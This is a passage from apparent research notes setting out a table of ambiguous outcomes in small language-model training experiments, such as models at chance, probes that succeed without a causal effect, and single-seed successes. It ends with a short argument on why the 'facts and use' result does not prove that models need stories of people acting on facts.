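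| Result | Why it is ambiguous | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Every small model is at chance on everything | The facts may be too rare, the model too small or the training too short | More statements, a larger model and longer runs |
| "Facts only" models fail the direct questions too, but "facts and use" models pass everything | The stories may have helped the model store facts in a usable form, as the celebrity biographies did, without teaching it to act on them | Replace the stories with more reworded statements about the practice services |
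| The small model needs the stories and the larger one doesn't | Missing examples and small size both explain the small model's failure | Find out how many stories each size needs |
| The probe succeeds but copying the hidden state changes nothing | The model may not use the information, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer | Try the same copy in a model that decides correctly |
| One seed in three succeeds | The text may be close to a threshold, so the average describes none of the models | More seeds and a larger amount of text |
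| Models beat chance without the facts | The names or neutral passages reveal the requirement | Assign the requirements again and rewrite the passages |

The second of these results is the most likely to mislead, because the stories both show people using facts and mention the practice services in new wordings. The result therefore doesn't prove that models need to read about people using facts. New wordings alone may be enough, since no one in the celebrity biographies was acting on anything.
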